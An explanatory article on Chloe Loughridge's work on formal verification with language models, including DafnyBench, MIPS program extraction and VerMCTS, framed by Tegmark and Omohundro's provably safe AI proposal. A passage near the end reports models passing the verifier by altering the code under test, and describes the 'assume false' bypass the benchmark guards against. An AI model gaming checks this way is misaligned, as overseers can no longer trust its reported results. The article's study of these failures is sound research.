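# Chloe Loughridge on formal verification with language models and provably safe AI

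## Loughridge at Harvard, program verification and the 2023 proposal for provably safe AI

Chloe Loughridge is an AI researcher who studied at Harvard College and has published on formal verification with language models. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models could supply the missing parts of such proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

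Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of Loughridge's co-authors, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, proposed controlling very capable AI by building it to provably satisfy requirements that people set. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) called this the only path to controllable AI of that kind. The plan depends on machines that can prove programs correct quickly and at scale, and Loughridge's papers contain early measurements of how well machines could do this.

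*DafnyBench* has ten authors from five universities and one company. Loughridge and Qinyi Sun of MIT contributed equally and are listed alphabetically. Tegmark is the last author, and Nada Amin, an assistant professor of computer science at Harvard, is next to last. Amin's Meetup biography describes her as combining programming languages and AI to create systems that are "correct by construction". Loughridge's conference profile on Researchr lists three papers, all co-authored with Amin and all from a January 2025 workshop on Dafny.

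Loughridge's public position comes mainly from joint papers like these, so Loughridge's co-authors share it. The premise of *DafnyBench* is that AI will soon make formal verification much easier and may one day automate it fully, which would bring its cost close to zero. The paper's argument is about buggy software, and it cites the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket and a security hole that remained for 25 years in the Bash shell, a basic component of Unix systems. The June 2024 version does not cite Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal.

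### The AI Safety Student Team

In *AISST’s 2024 Summer in Research* (2024), the AI Safety Student Team, a Harvard student group, describes *DafnyBench* as part of a larger project on using formal verification to develop "reliable and safe AI". The team lists Loughridge as a member and gives her class as 2024.

Alexander Davies, then a Harvard undergraduate, founded the group in spring 2022 as the Harvard AI Safety Team. He told The Harvard Crimson that he had come across the arguments about serious risks to humanity while doing machine learning research, and that he wanted to build the intellectual community he had lacked. By March 2023 the team had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and roughly 50 other students were in its fellowship programme. Members were already doing their own research, for instance on detecting anomalous behaviour in AI systems.

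The AI Safety Student Team states in *Our Mission* that it aims to reduce catastrophic risks from AI through research, education and capacity building. Its concerns include chemical and biological weapons designed with AI, a gradual loss of human control as people delegate more decisions, and systems that develop their own goals during training.

Students usually first encounter these ideas in a reading group. The AI Safety Student Team runs a semester-long reading group on technical topics such as interpretability, learning from human feedback and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and another on policy. It also runs Saturday technical training sessions, members' meetings and research projects. The topics it advertises for its introductory course do not include formal verification.

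The student team's review of summer 2024 counts more than 24 papers and policy works by members since 1 June. It lists *DafnyBench* under "other technical work", outside its main headings of robustness, interpretability, governance and model behaviour. The listing is good evidence that Loughridge belonged to the team and that the team publicised her paper, but poor evidence that the team shaped the research. According to the review, some members arrive ready to contribute and others learn through the team's programmes, but it does not specify which was true of Loughridge. The preprint is dated 12 June 2024, so most of the work must have been done before that summer. The acknowledgements list seven people, including Rustan Leino, the designer of Dafny, but do not mention the student team. Neither document indicates that the team supervised the paper.

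### What a proof adds to testing

A programmer tests a function by running it on some inputs and checking the outputs. If the function adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, a thousand tests cover only a thousand values of n, while a proof covers every value. This matters when an attacker is searching for an input the tests missed.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, traces program verification to the 1960s, when Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra developed logical methods for reasoning about programs. Even small proofs took so much labour that the work stayed largely theoretical for decades. Two families of tools then made it practical. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq (now Rocq) check each step of a proof that a person constructs. Verification languages such as Dafny and Verus attach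 the proof to the program and pass the routine logic to an automated solver, so the developer has to help only where the solver gets stuck. The second approach is quicker but somewhat more limited in what it can express.

However, verification is still expensive. By Loughridge and colleagues' estimate, proving a program correct can require over ten times the effort that went into writing the program. Tan reports that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for each line of code. Developers therefore reserve verification for components where a fault would do great damage, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography.

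### A loop in Dafny

Here is the summing function in Dafny. The "requires" line is a precondition, which must hold before the code runs. The "ensures" line is a postcondition, which the code guarantees will hold afterwards.

```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
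  {
    i := i + 1;  // move to the next number
    s := s + i;  // add it to the total
  }
}
```

The two lines that begin with "invariant" are annotations that help the verifier find a proof and have no effect when the program runs. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The important one here is s = i(i+1)/2, which means that s holds the sum of the numbers up to i. The verifier checks three things about it.

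1. It holds at the start. Both i and s are 0, and 0 × 1 / 2 = 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. Assume that s = i(i+1)/2 at the top of a pass. The pass raises i by one and adds the new value to s, so s becomes i(i+1)/2 + (i+1), which equals (i+1)(i+2)/2. That is the same formula with i+1 in place of i.
3. It gives the postcondition at the end. The loop stops once i is no longer less than n. The other invariant keeps i from exceeding n, so i = n, and the formula turns into s = n(n+1)/2.

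This is a proof by induction, so it covers every n without anyone running the program. Dafny also requires a proof that the loop ends. It finds this one automatically, because n − i shrinks with every pass and the loop stops when that difference reaches zero.

Deleting the line s == i * (i + 1) / 2 doesn't change what the program computes, but the verifier then rejects it. The verifier cannot step through the loop, since n might be any number, so it treats the variables that the loop changes as unknowns restricted only by the invariants. With the remaining invariant it can still derive that i = n at the end, but it can derive nothing about s. For n = 3, the value s = 7 is consistent with the available facts, but the postcondition requires 6. Such a rejection means that the verifier found no proof, but the program may still be correct.

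A true statement about the loop may also be useless as an invariant. In this program s never goes below zero, but "s ≥ 0" alone fails the second check, because if i could be −10, the next pass would add −9 to s and could make it negative. The check succeeds once the invariant also says that i is never negative, though it is still far too weak to prove the postcondition. An invariant that passes the first two checks is called inductive, and *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (2024), from Microsoft Research, uses language models to search for such invariants. *DafnyBench* tests models on a similar task, using programs with their annotations removed.

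The verifier does not protect against a bad specification. One example in *DafnyBench* is a method that searches a list for the first item with some property and returns its position, or the length of the list if there is no such item. One postcondition requires the answer to lie between zero and the length, and another requires it to be either the length or the position of an item with the property. A program that always returned the length would satisfy both. Only the remaining postcondition, that no earlier item has the property, rules this out. Tan therefore counts writing the specification as a separate bottleneck from finding the proof, because if the specification is subtly wrong, the proof still succeeds and the bug remains.

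### What Tegmark and Omohundro proposed

The 2023 proposal would extend this technique from small programs to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Tegmark and Omohundro regard the usual approach, fine-tuning neural networks to behave more as people prefer, as valuable but inadequate against an adversary, which might be an AGI itself or a person misusing one. They start from the premise that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explained that he means "provable" in the strong sense that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not in the sense of persuading a judge.

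Under the proposal, developers would train a neural network to discover how to do something, extract what it has learned as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets a specification. The result would be proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four tasks.

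The first of the four steps is discovering the algorithms and knowledge, where they think machine learning already beats people on many tasks. The second is writing the specification, which they want people to control, with AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is left out. The last two, which they consider the really hard ones, are generating code that meets the specification and generating the proof that it does. People have done both for an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, but only with "gargantuan effort", in the proposal's words.

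Under the 2023 proposal, the deployed system would generally not be a neural network, which its authors call controversial. They argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn. A network's output varies smoothly with its parameters, so training can improve it in small steps, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such gradient to follow. This advantage no longer matters once training is over, and they expect that conventional code could then carry out the same algorithm with no loss of performance. Code is also much easier to reason about than the "messy" interior of a language model.

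They see two ways to get the code. A language model could write it directly, as a physicist puts an intuition about falling objects into equations. But a model may need to reach the level of AGI before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code, in which case the method would arrive too late. Alternatively, a separate AI could study the trained network, with access to every connection and activation. This is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a neural network has learned by examining its internals. Its most ambitious goal, in the proposal, is to convert that algorithm into verified code.

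The plan relies on proofs being harder to find than to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but checking any one of them is quick. The checker can also be short: one for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, as long as it did not write the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to speed up the search by splitting proofs into parts. If a proof of length 2n has 2^(2n) candidates, searching for its two halves separately involves only 2^n + 2^n. With n = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of about a trillion.

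The proposal also calls for a global standard under which powerful hardware would run only code that comes with a proof of compliance. A DNA synthesis machine would not run without a proof that the job was safe, and the same would apply to drones and AI chips. Society would agree on the safety standards, much as it does for new medicines, but the hardware would enforce them automatically.

The claim that this is the *only* path rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that, because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find out how.

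The 2023 proposal suggests starting with easier targets than a specification for "don't drive humanity extinct", such as a proof that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. It gives Dafny as a good example of an existing tool, with the drawback that users must supply loop invariants and similar hints. In a later post, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber rate tools like Dafny as the best developed of those the programme needs, provided that someone supplies accurate specifications.

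The proposal closes with a list of research problems. One is to automate formal verification, and another is to assemble a large database of correct programs with their specifications and proofs, like the collections that had already helped AI prove mathematical theorems. A further problem is to extract algorithms from trained networks. Researchers would take a known algorithm, ideally as verified Dafny code, and use it to produce training data, such as lists of numbers before and after sorting. They would train a network on the data, and someone else would have to recover whatever sorting method it had learned.

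## February 2024: turning neural networks into code and searching for verified programs

In February 2024 Loughridge was a middle author of two papers on producing code that people can trust. The first is about extracting a program from a trained neural network, which is the more ambitious of the two routes in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. In the second, a language model writes a program together with its proof, and a verifier checks each piece along the way.

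*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis (MIPS), a method for automatically generating a program from a trained neural network. The preprint describes provably safe AI as the ultimate goal and cites the 2023 proposal. Loughridge is sixth of ten authors and Tegmark is last. The journal version, published in December 2024, credits Loughridge with software, writing and investigation, each shared with at least five others.

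### From a trained network to a Python program

MIPS works on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and use a list of numbers called the hidden state as memory. At step i, the network computes a new state from the old state and the current input, h_i = f(h_(i−1), x_i), and then an output from the new state, y_i = g(h_i). The functions f and g are small neural networks, and training adjusts their weights.

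Binary addition is a good example because the paper works it through to a proof. The network reads two ten-digit binary numbers in parallel, lowest digits first, and must output the digits of their sum.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task, since a small network leaves less to interpret. It trains five networks at each of a range of sizes until one gets every answer right on a batch of 65,536 test examples. For binary addition, it found a network whose hidden state has only two numbers.

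The weights of that network still look random, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, multiplying the hidden state by any invertible matrix A doesn't change the network's output, as long as the network multiplies by A⁻¹ wherever it reads the state. MIPS therefore converts the weights to a simple standard form, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. When the task was to add up the last five inputs, the program extracted without this clean-up was full of constants such as 483 and −187. With the clean-up, the program just stored the last five inputs and added them.

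Next, MIPS makes the hidden states discrete. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 states from the addition network, they found four tight clusters, although a state can in principle take any value. Four clusters can encode two bits, which here are the output digit and the carry. The network therefore behaves as a finite state machine, a device with a fixed set of states and a table of rules for moving between them. To work out which cluster stands for which pair of bits, MIPS tries all 4! = 24 labellings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of possible labellings grows very quickly with the number of bits, reaching 40,320 for three bits and about 21 trillion for four.

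For other tasks, which involve whole numbers, MIPS uses an integer autoencoder, an algorithm that finds a regular grid in the hidden states and replaces each state with its grid coordinates. For example, if the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5. The states equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS can use those four integers instead.

What remains is a lookup table, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces it, a technique called symbolic regression. For bits, it can always write out every combination of inputs that gives a 1. If only the number of 1s among the inputs matters, it also tries a formula based on their sum, and it keeps the shorter version. For integers, it tries a linear formula first and otherwise searches through formulas of up to six symbols. It then inserts the formulas into a Python template. This is the program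 for addition, with clearer variable names:

```
def add(s, t):
    digit = 0; carry = 0
    result = []
    for i in range(10):
        new_digit = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
        new_carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
        digit = new_digit; carry = new_carry
        result.append(digit)
    return result
```

The symbol ^ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads their binary digits with the lowest first, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first column has two 1s, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The second column has one 1 plus the carry, so it also outputs 0 and carries 1. The third has only the carry, so it outputs 1. The result is 0, 0, 1, which is 4. Engineers call this method a ripple-carry adder, and MIPS recovered it without using any human code.

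Some of the extracted programs are less readable. For the logical AND of two bits, which Python can express in three words, MIPS produced a correct program with a six-clause condition.

### Proving the extracted adder correct

Michaud and colleagues translated the adder into Dafny by hand. After they added annotations, including a loop invariant for the carry, the verifier proved that the output always equals the result of Dafny's own addition. They present this as proof that the program adds any binary numbers, not just those in the test set, but the Dafny code requires inputs of exactly ten digits. There are 2^10 × 2^10 = 1,048,576 possible pairs of such inputs, so a computer could test them all.

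The adder therefore demonstrates the full route from network to proof, but on a problem where exhaustive testing would have been enough. The proof also applies to the hand-made translation, so a translation mistake could leave an error in the Python program undetected. The authors write that this manual work should ideally be automated. A few months later, *DafnyBench* tested one part of it, supplying the annotations.

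### Results on 62 tasks

The authors wrote a set of algorithmic tasks and dropped any that their networks could not learn perfectly, because they wanted to test extraction, not learning. On the remaining 62, they compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. A task counted as solved only if the resulting Python program was 100% accurate. MIPS solved 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. So both solved 19, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19.

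GPT-4 Turbo and MIPS had very different information. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts to guess the rule from two lists of ten items. Each of the networks behind MIPS trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 examples, or about 41 million examples. But GPT-4 Turbo could draw on a vast amount of human code. Michaud and colleagues say their benchmark can never show that MIPS is better than a language model, only that it solves some tasks where a language model fails. Language models have improved so much since then that even this comparison is now of historical interest.

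The limits of MIPS itself are easier to see from the journal version by Michaud and colleagues, which lists the kind of formula that each task requires. Grouping the results that way gives this table:

| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Boolean (bits) | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Other integer formulas | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| Outside the scope of MIPS | 2 | 0 | 2 |

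MIPS almost always succeeded when the rule was linear, such as repeating an earlier item or adding up the last few. It usually failed on more complicated integer rules. For example, it could add numbers in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and keep a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

The paper identifies two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden states are too noisy, so the lookup table has a few wrong entries. A person could still guess the formula from such a table, but the automatic search needs an exact match. In other cases, such as finding the most common item in a list, the network computes with continuous quantities, so there is no finite state machine to extract. According to the paper, both problems can probably be reduced, and many of the failures were narrow.

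### Extraction from larger networks

The networks in the test were tiny compared with a language model, with at most 81 numbers in their hidden state. Michaud and colleagues call MIPS a "modest first attempt" and list what would have to come next, including much larger networks, non-integer data and transformers, the type of network behind language models. The journal version presents MIPS as a proof of concept that automatic extraction is not impossible.

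Others have since worked on transformers. *Weights to Code* (2026), which uses MIPS as its baseline, trains a special transformer whose internal computation is discrete by design, so the network doesn't have to be made discrete after training. It gets comparable results on the tasks it shares with MIPS. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts simple programs from small transformers that each learned a single synthetic task, and leaves open whether the same method would work for language models.

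*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) searches for code that approximates individual attention heads in language models. An attention head controls which parts of the text the model draws on. Such code could replace a substantial fraction of the heads without changing the model's behaviour much. This is progress in scale, but the code is only approximate and the rest of the model is still a neural network, so the result is not a program that anyone could verify as a whole.

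A proof about an extracted program may not hold for the original network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), which extracts finite state machines from recurrent networks, notes that proofs about the machine carry over to the network only under additional conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would mostly avoid this problem by replacing the network with the extracted code. But the code would then have to do everything the network did, and none of these papers extracts code that can do this for a language model.

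### Searching for a program and its proof

A language model can also write the verified program directly. *Verified Multi-Step Synthesis using Large Language Models and Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Brandfonbrener, Raja et al., 2024) presents a method for this, later named VerMCTS. Loughridge is fourth of ten authors on the February 2024 version and fifth of eleven on the later one, and Amin is last on both. The Harvard College Research Program partly funded Loughridge's work on the project.

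If a model writes a complete program before running the verifier and starts again whenever verification fails, it discards correct parts along with wrong ones. Suppose a program has five parts and the model gets each part right half the time. Only one complete attempt in 32 will succeed, so on average the model writes 160 parts. If the verifier could check each part as soon as it was finished, the model would need about two attempts per part, or ten in total.

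Part of a program can pass the verifier and still be useless later, for instance a definition that makes the final proof impossible, so the search has to be able to go back. VerMCTS does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is the prompt, each further node is an unfinished program, and each branch adds some code. Standard versions of the method evaluate a position by simulating the game to its end. Here the language model would have to finish the program many times, so VerMCTS runs the verifier on the unfinished program instead.

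The verifier's answer gives an unfinished program a score of +1 if everything so far verifies, −1 if it contains a definite error, and 0 if it is too early to tell. One of the paper's examples defines a data type for arithmetic expressions in Dafny. The score is 0 after "datatype Expr =", because the definition has no content yet, and +1 once the model adds a first case, for constants. A later function scores −1 because it has a clause that does not belong there, but the verifier can confirm the mistake only when the function is complete.

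Each round of the search goes as follows:

1. The search selects a node. It prefers nodes with a high average score, but adds a bonus of p × c × √(log N_parent / N), where N counts the visits to the node, N_parent counts the visits to its parent, and c sets how much the search explores. Rarely visited nodes therefore get another chance.
2. The language model extends the program, one line at a time in Dafny or one command at a time in Coq, until the score is +1 or −1 or the attempt reaches a length limit.
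3. If the score is +1, the tree gains two new nodes. One is the extended program, and the other is a copy of the old one, from which the model can later try something different. The factor p in the bonus is 1 for the extension and 0.2 for the copy, so the search tends to go forward. If the attempt fails, the tree gains nothing.
4. The search passes the score back up the tree to update the averages.

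*VerMCTS* (2025), a summary for the January 2025 workshop on Dafny, describes the score as an estimate of an upper bound on a program's value. Adding more code cannot make a program succeed if it already contains an error, and a program that has passed so far may still fail.

### How well the search worked

The February 2024 test has five problems, which the authors turned into 13 prompts by varying the language and adding hints. In one, the model has to define arithmetic expressions, write an optimiser that removes additions of zero, and prove that the optimiser never changes the value of an expression. Another asks for insertion into a binary search tree and a proof that the tree stays correctly ordered. The model was Phind-CodeLlama-34B-v2, an open model that was already weaker than GPT-4 at the time. These are some of the results:

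| Problem | Search runs that succeeded within 10 minutes | Complete programs that the verifier accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser keeps values (Dafny) | 5 of 10 | 0 of 100 |
| Optimiser removes every zero (Dafny) | 1 of 10 | 0 of 100 |
| Binary search tree (Dafny) | 4 of 10 | 2 of 100 |
| Repeated list item (Dafny) | 4 of 10 | 1 of 100 |
| Repeated list item (Coq) | 8 of 10 | 0 of 100 |
| Factorial is positive (Coq) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 100 |
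| Optimiser keeps values (Coq) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 100 |

The search solved 11 of the 13 prompts at least once, and sampling complete programs solved 7. ChatGPT with GPT-4 solved 3 when it had to write the whole program unaided, and 10 when it could run the verifier and received the problem in steps.

A search run takes longer than writing one program, so the table's two columns are not directly comparable, and time is a better guide. Sampling needed about 70 minutes on average for each correct search-tree program, while four in ten search runs produced one within six minutes. In May 2024, *VerMCTS*, by Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, used a fairer measure called pass@T, the proportion of runs that succeed before the model has written T tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). With a budget of 5,000 tokens, the search succeeded about 30 percentage points more often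 than repeated sampling across 15 problems, nine in Dafny and six in Coq.

Hints account for part of the success in Coq. On the factorial problem, telling the model to load a standard tool for arithmetic proofs raised the success rate from zero to nine in ten. For the optimiser, the hints in the revised paper include the full command that proves the hardest case.

The model also had to write the specifications, so it could in principle have proved something easier than the prompt asked for. Brandfonbrener and colleagues inspected the February results by hand and found that this was rare. In the revision they added automatic checks. The check for the factorial problem uses the model's own lemma to try to prove that fac(n) > 0 for every n. This catches a lemma that is too weak, but a function named "fac" that always returned 1 would still pass.

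The authors call the search "blind" because it uses only the score and ignores the verifier's error messages. They also tried training the model on corrections of its mistakes. Training on nine examples of correct Dafny syntax, all from an unrelated problem, raised the success rate on the Dafny optimiser from five in ten to ten in ten, but reduced it on the binary search tree from four in ten to zero.

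## June to November 2024: DafnyBench and a model trained to annotate programs

The February search experiments used only five problems, too few to show how well language models handle verification in general. In June 2024 Loughridge and colleagues released *DafnyBench*, a test of 782 Dafny programs totaling about 53,000 lines of code. A model receives a program without its annotations and has to write new ones that satisfy the verifier. In November Loughridge, Gabriel Poesia of Stanford University and Amin trained small models to do a similar task.

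### Why the authors wanted a larger benchmark

*DafnyBench* estimates that verifying code can take more than ten times the work of writing it. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post on Dafny's blog, cites CompCert, a verified C compiler whose proofs are about eight times as long as the compiler. Dafny programs may need much less proof. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) covers ten real-world algorithms and data structures, for which the specifications and proofs were only 1.14 times as long as the ordinary code and its tests. But length is a poor guide to effort, and the same study found that the manual work of helping the verifier could be considerable and hard to predict.

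Loughridge and colleagues expect language models to reduce this effort by writing the annotations. As in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the model would not have to be reliable, because the verifier would reject its bad attempts.

Mathematics was an encouraging precedent. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025), a later paper that Tegmark co-authored, notes that benchmarks for theorem proving came to include more than 100,000 theorems. On one of them, the success rate of AI tools rose from 21% to over 82% within a few years. Verification had nothing of that size. The two main collections of Dafny programs for testing AI were Clover, with 66 programs, and dafny-synthesis, with 153.

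*DafnyBench* is a step towards the database of verified programs that the 2023 proposal called for. However, the abstract of the paper's final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, does not mention AI safety.

### Building the benchmark

DafnyBench contains 782 programs. Of these, 556 came from a collection of about 15,000 Dafny files on the code-sharing website GitHub, after the removal of near-copies and files that Dafny could not verify, among others. Another 62 programs came from Clover and 164 from dafny-synthesis. These two numbers differ slightly from the totals above.

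To find near-copies, they treated each file as a set of short text fragments. The similarity of two files A and B is the number of fragments they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, two files with 100 fragments each, 80 of them shared, have a similarity of 80/120, or about 0.67. Comparing 15,000 files this way would be slow because they make more than 112 million pairs, so DafnyBench used a shortcut called minhash. A hash function assigns each fragment an effectively random number, and only the smallest number from each file is kept. Two files have the same smallest number when the lowest-numbered fragment in their combined set belongs to both, and the probability of this equals J(A, B). Repeating the process with 250 functions gives each file a short fingerprint that is quick to compare.

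This filter compares text, so it can keep two differently written solutions to the same exercise. That probably happened often, because many of the programs appear to be coursework or practice exercises, judging by the names of their source repositories. Bursuc and colleagues later turned part of DafnyBench into 443 tasks and, after comparing the tasks' descriptions and specifications, classed 42% as near-duplicates. The benchmark therefore probably contains far fewer distinct problems than programs.

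### Restoring the missing annotations

For each test, the authors deleted the assertions and loop invariants from a program without marking where they had been. They kept the code, preconditions and postconditions.

One of the programs is a binary search, which looks for a number x in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where x could be. This is its main loop with the invariants in place and shorter variable names:

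```
while lo <= hi
  invariant 0 <= lo <= hi + 1 <= a.Length
  invariant x !in a[..lo] && x !in a[hi + 1..]
{
  mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
  if a[mid] < x { lo := mid + 1; }
  else if a[mid] > x { hi := mid - 1; }
  else { return mid; }
}
return -1;
```

The first invariant keeps the search inside the list. The second means that x is in neither the part before position lo nor the part after position hi. When the loop ends, lo equals hi + 1, so those two parts make up the whole list, and the program correctly returns −1 for "not found".

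Without the invariants, Dafny reports two errors. It cannot rule out that the program reads outside the list, and it cannot prove the postcondition for the case where the program returns −1. A model that fails receives messages like these and tries again, with up to ten attempts in total. An attempt succeeds if it meets three conditions:

1. Dafny verifies the program.
2. The preconditions and postconditions are all still there.
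3. The program does not bypass the verifier, either by switching it off or by telling it to assume something false.

The third condition is necessary because anything follows from a contradiction. If a model adds "assume false" to the binary search and leaves out the invariants, Dafny reports no errors, just as it does for the real proof.

### The 2024 results

Loughridge and colleagues tested five models. They also ran the verifier on the stripped programs without any model, and 26.9% passed, since Dafny can often find a proof unaided. A model's overall score therefore includes many programs that needed no help. The last column below removes them:

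| Model | Programs verified | Share of programs that needed annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% | 56% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.8% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 23% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 28.0% | 2% |
| No model | 26.9% | 0% |

If Claude 3 Opus never broke a program that already passed, it solved (67.8 − 26.9) / (100 − 26.9) = 56% of the rest. If it did break some, it solved more than 56% of the programs that didn't already pass. CodeLlama-7b, a small open model, added almost nothing to the 26.9% that already passed.

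The success rate rose from about 54% on the first try to near 65% after a few tries, then levelled off. Some of that gain could have come from retrying alone, since a model's answers vary, so it is unclear how much the error messages helped.

Success also fell as programs grew longer and needed more annotations. Some decline is expected because one missing annotation can make the whole proof fail. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each annotation right, independently of the others, it would complete 73% of programs with three annotations but only 35% of those with ten. Real software is usually much longer than these programs, which average about 68 lines.

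Unnecessary annotations can also cause failure. The prompt asked for the strongest possible annotations, but Dafny rejects a program if it can't prove every invariant, even one that the rest of the proof doesn't need. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a tool that removes such invariants. The tool raised the scores of two later Claude models on DafnyBench by about three percentage points.

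Banerjee and colleagues gained another ten or eleven points by giving the models eight general hints about Dafny. One hint is to assert that the first n items of a list of length n are the whole list. This is obvious to a person, but the verifier may not use the fact until someone writes it down. Part of the difficulty of DafnyBench is therefore knowing how Dafny's verifier behaves, rather than understanding why a program is correct.

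### Errors in the test

A model can meet all three conditions and still cheat. It has to return the whole program, so it can change the code as well as add annotations, although the prompt forbids this. Banerjee and colleagues give an example in which a model started a variable b at a instead of a + 1, then supplied the invariant a ≤ b ≤ n. The altered program passes, but its proof does not apply to the original, where the invariant fails at the start if a equals n, because b is then n + 1.

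Banerjee and colleagues also found that 70 of the 782 stripped programs did not compile. The script that deleted annotations sometimes removed only the first line of a multi-line invariant, leaving lines that were invalid on their own. Repairing these programs raised the two Claude models' scores by almost four points. A model could sometimes have made the repair itself, since the leftover lines contained most of the invariant.

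Undetected changes to the code would make the 2024 scores too high, and broken programs would make them too low. Nobody has reported how far the two effects cancel out for Claude 3 Opus, so its score of 67.8% is best read as approximate.

Loughridge and colleagues note that scores may also be inflated because the GitHub programs were public with their annotations, and a model may have seen the answers during training. *Toward Automated Contamination free Dafny Benchmark Generation*, a talk from January 2026, raises the same problem with Dafny benchmarks generally. It proposes generating new Dafny programs automatically from descriptions of programming problems, and the first trial produced 76.

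### Programs that come with a specification

The other main limitation that Loughridge and colleagues name is that DafnyBench does not test whether a model can write the right specification. Every program comes with a specification, and some of these are poor. The binary search, for example, has two postconditions: if the answer is a valid position, x must be at that position, and if the answer is −1, x must not be in the list. A useless program that always returned −2 would satisfy both, because neither applies to that answer.

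Other specifications are so detailed that they repeat the code. One program from Clover computes x × 3, and its postcondition is that the result equals 3 × x. This is easy to prove, but the proof gives little protection against errors, since a programmer who misunderstood the task would probably make the same mistake in both the code and the specification.

An appendix to *DafnyBench* suggests how a future benchmark could grade specifications that models write. Each program would have examples of correct and incorrect behaviour, and a specification would earn points for allowing the correct ones and ruling out the incorrect ones. This would catch the binary search's weak postconditions if one of the incorrect examples returned −2. But, as the authors acknowledge, somebody would have to make sure that the examples captured what people wanted, so the difficulty of stating the intention precisely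 would move from the specification to the examples.

### A tool that only adds annotations

In DafnyBench, a model has to work out what the annotations are and where they go, then reproduce the entire program. The tool in *dafny-annotator* (Poesia, Loughridge and Amin, 2024) leaves only the first of these jobs to the model. It works in rounds:

1. The model reads the program and suggests five annotations, without giving their positions.
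2. The tool tries each suggestion everywhere that Dafny's grammar allows. For example, it tries an invariant on every loop.
3. It keeps the first annotation that Dafny can prove, even if the program as a whole still fails.
4. It starts again with the new program, and stops when Dafny verifies the postconditions or after five rounds.

The Dafny blog post illustrates this with a program that finds the whole-number square root of N. The answer r must satisfy r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². The program starts with r = 0 and adds one while (r + 1)² ≤ N. When the loop stops, Dafny can infer that N < (r + 1)², but not that r² ≤ N. Once the model generates the invariant r² ≤ N, Dafny can complete the proof.

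The tool only inserts annotations, so the model cannot get a program to verify by changing its code. This restriction also makes the search less flexible. VerMCTS could return to an earlier version of a program, but dafny-annotator never removes a line it has accepted. A true but useless annotation does not invalidate the proof, but it uses up one of the five rounds, and the tool cannot verify a program that needs six separate annotations. Two invariants that depend on each other are also hard to add, because Dafny rejects each one on its own and the model has to suggest both in a single line.

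### Training on synthetic programs

Poesia and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B, to predict missing annotations. They removed the last annotation from a verified program, then used the shortened program as the input and the removed annotation as the correct answer. They repeated this, working backward through the annotations until none were left, so a program with ten annotations gave ten training examples.

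Few Dafny programs exist, so they also had GPT-4o write new ones. GPT-4o first proposed ideas, such as checking whether a number is a perfect square, and turned them into short programs. It then added annotations to programs that did not yet verify and extended existing programs into more complicated ones. Dafny checked the results at each stage.

The resulting collection, DafnySynth, cost $10 and contains 699 programs. Dafny could fully verify only 46 of them, but the others were still useful because Dafny had accepted each of their annotations as true, even where it could not prove everything else about the program. After repeats were removed, 923 training examples remained.

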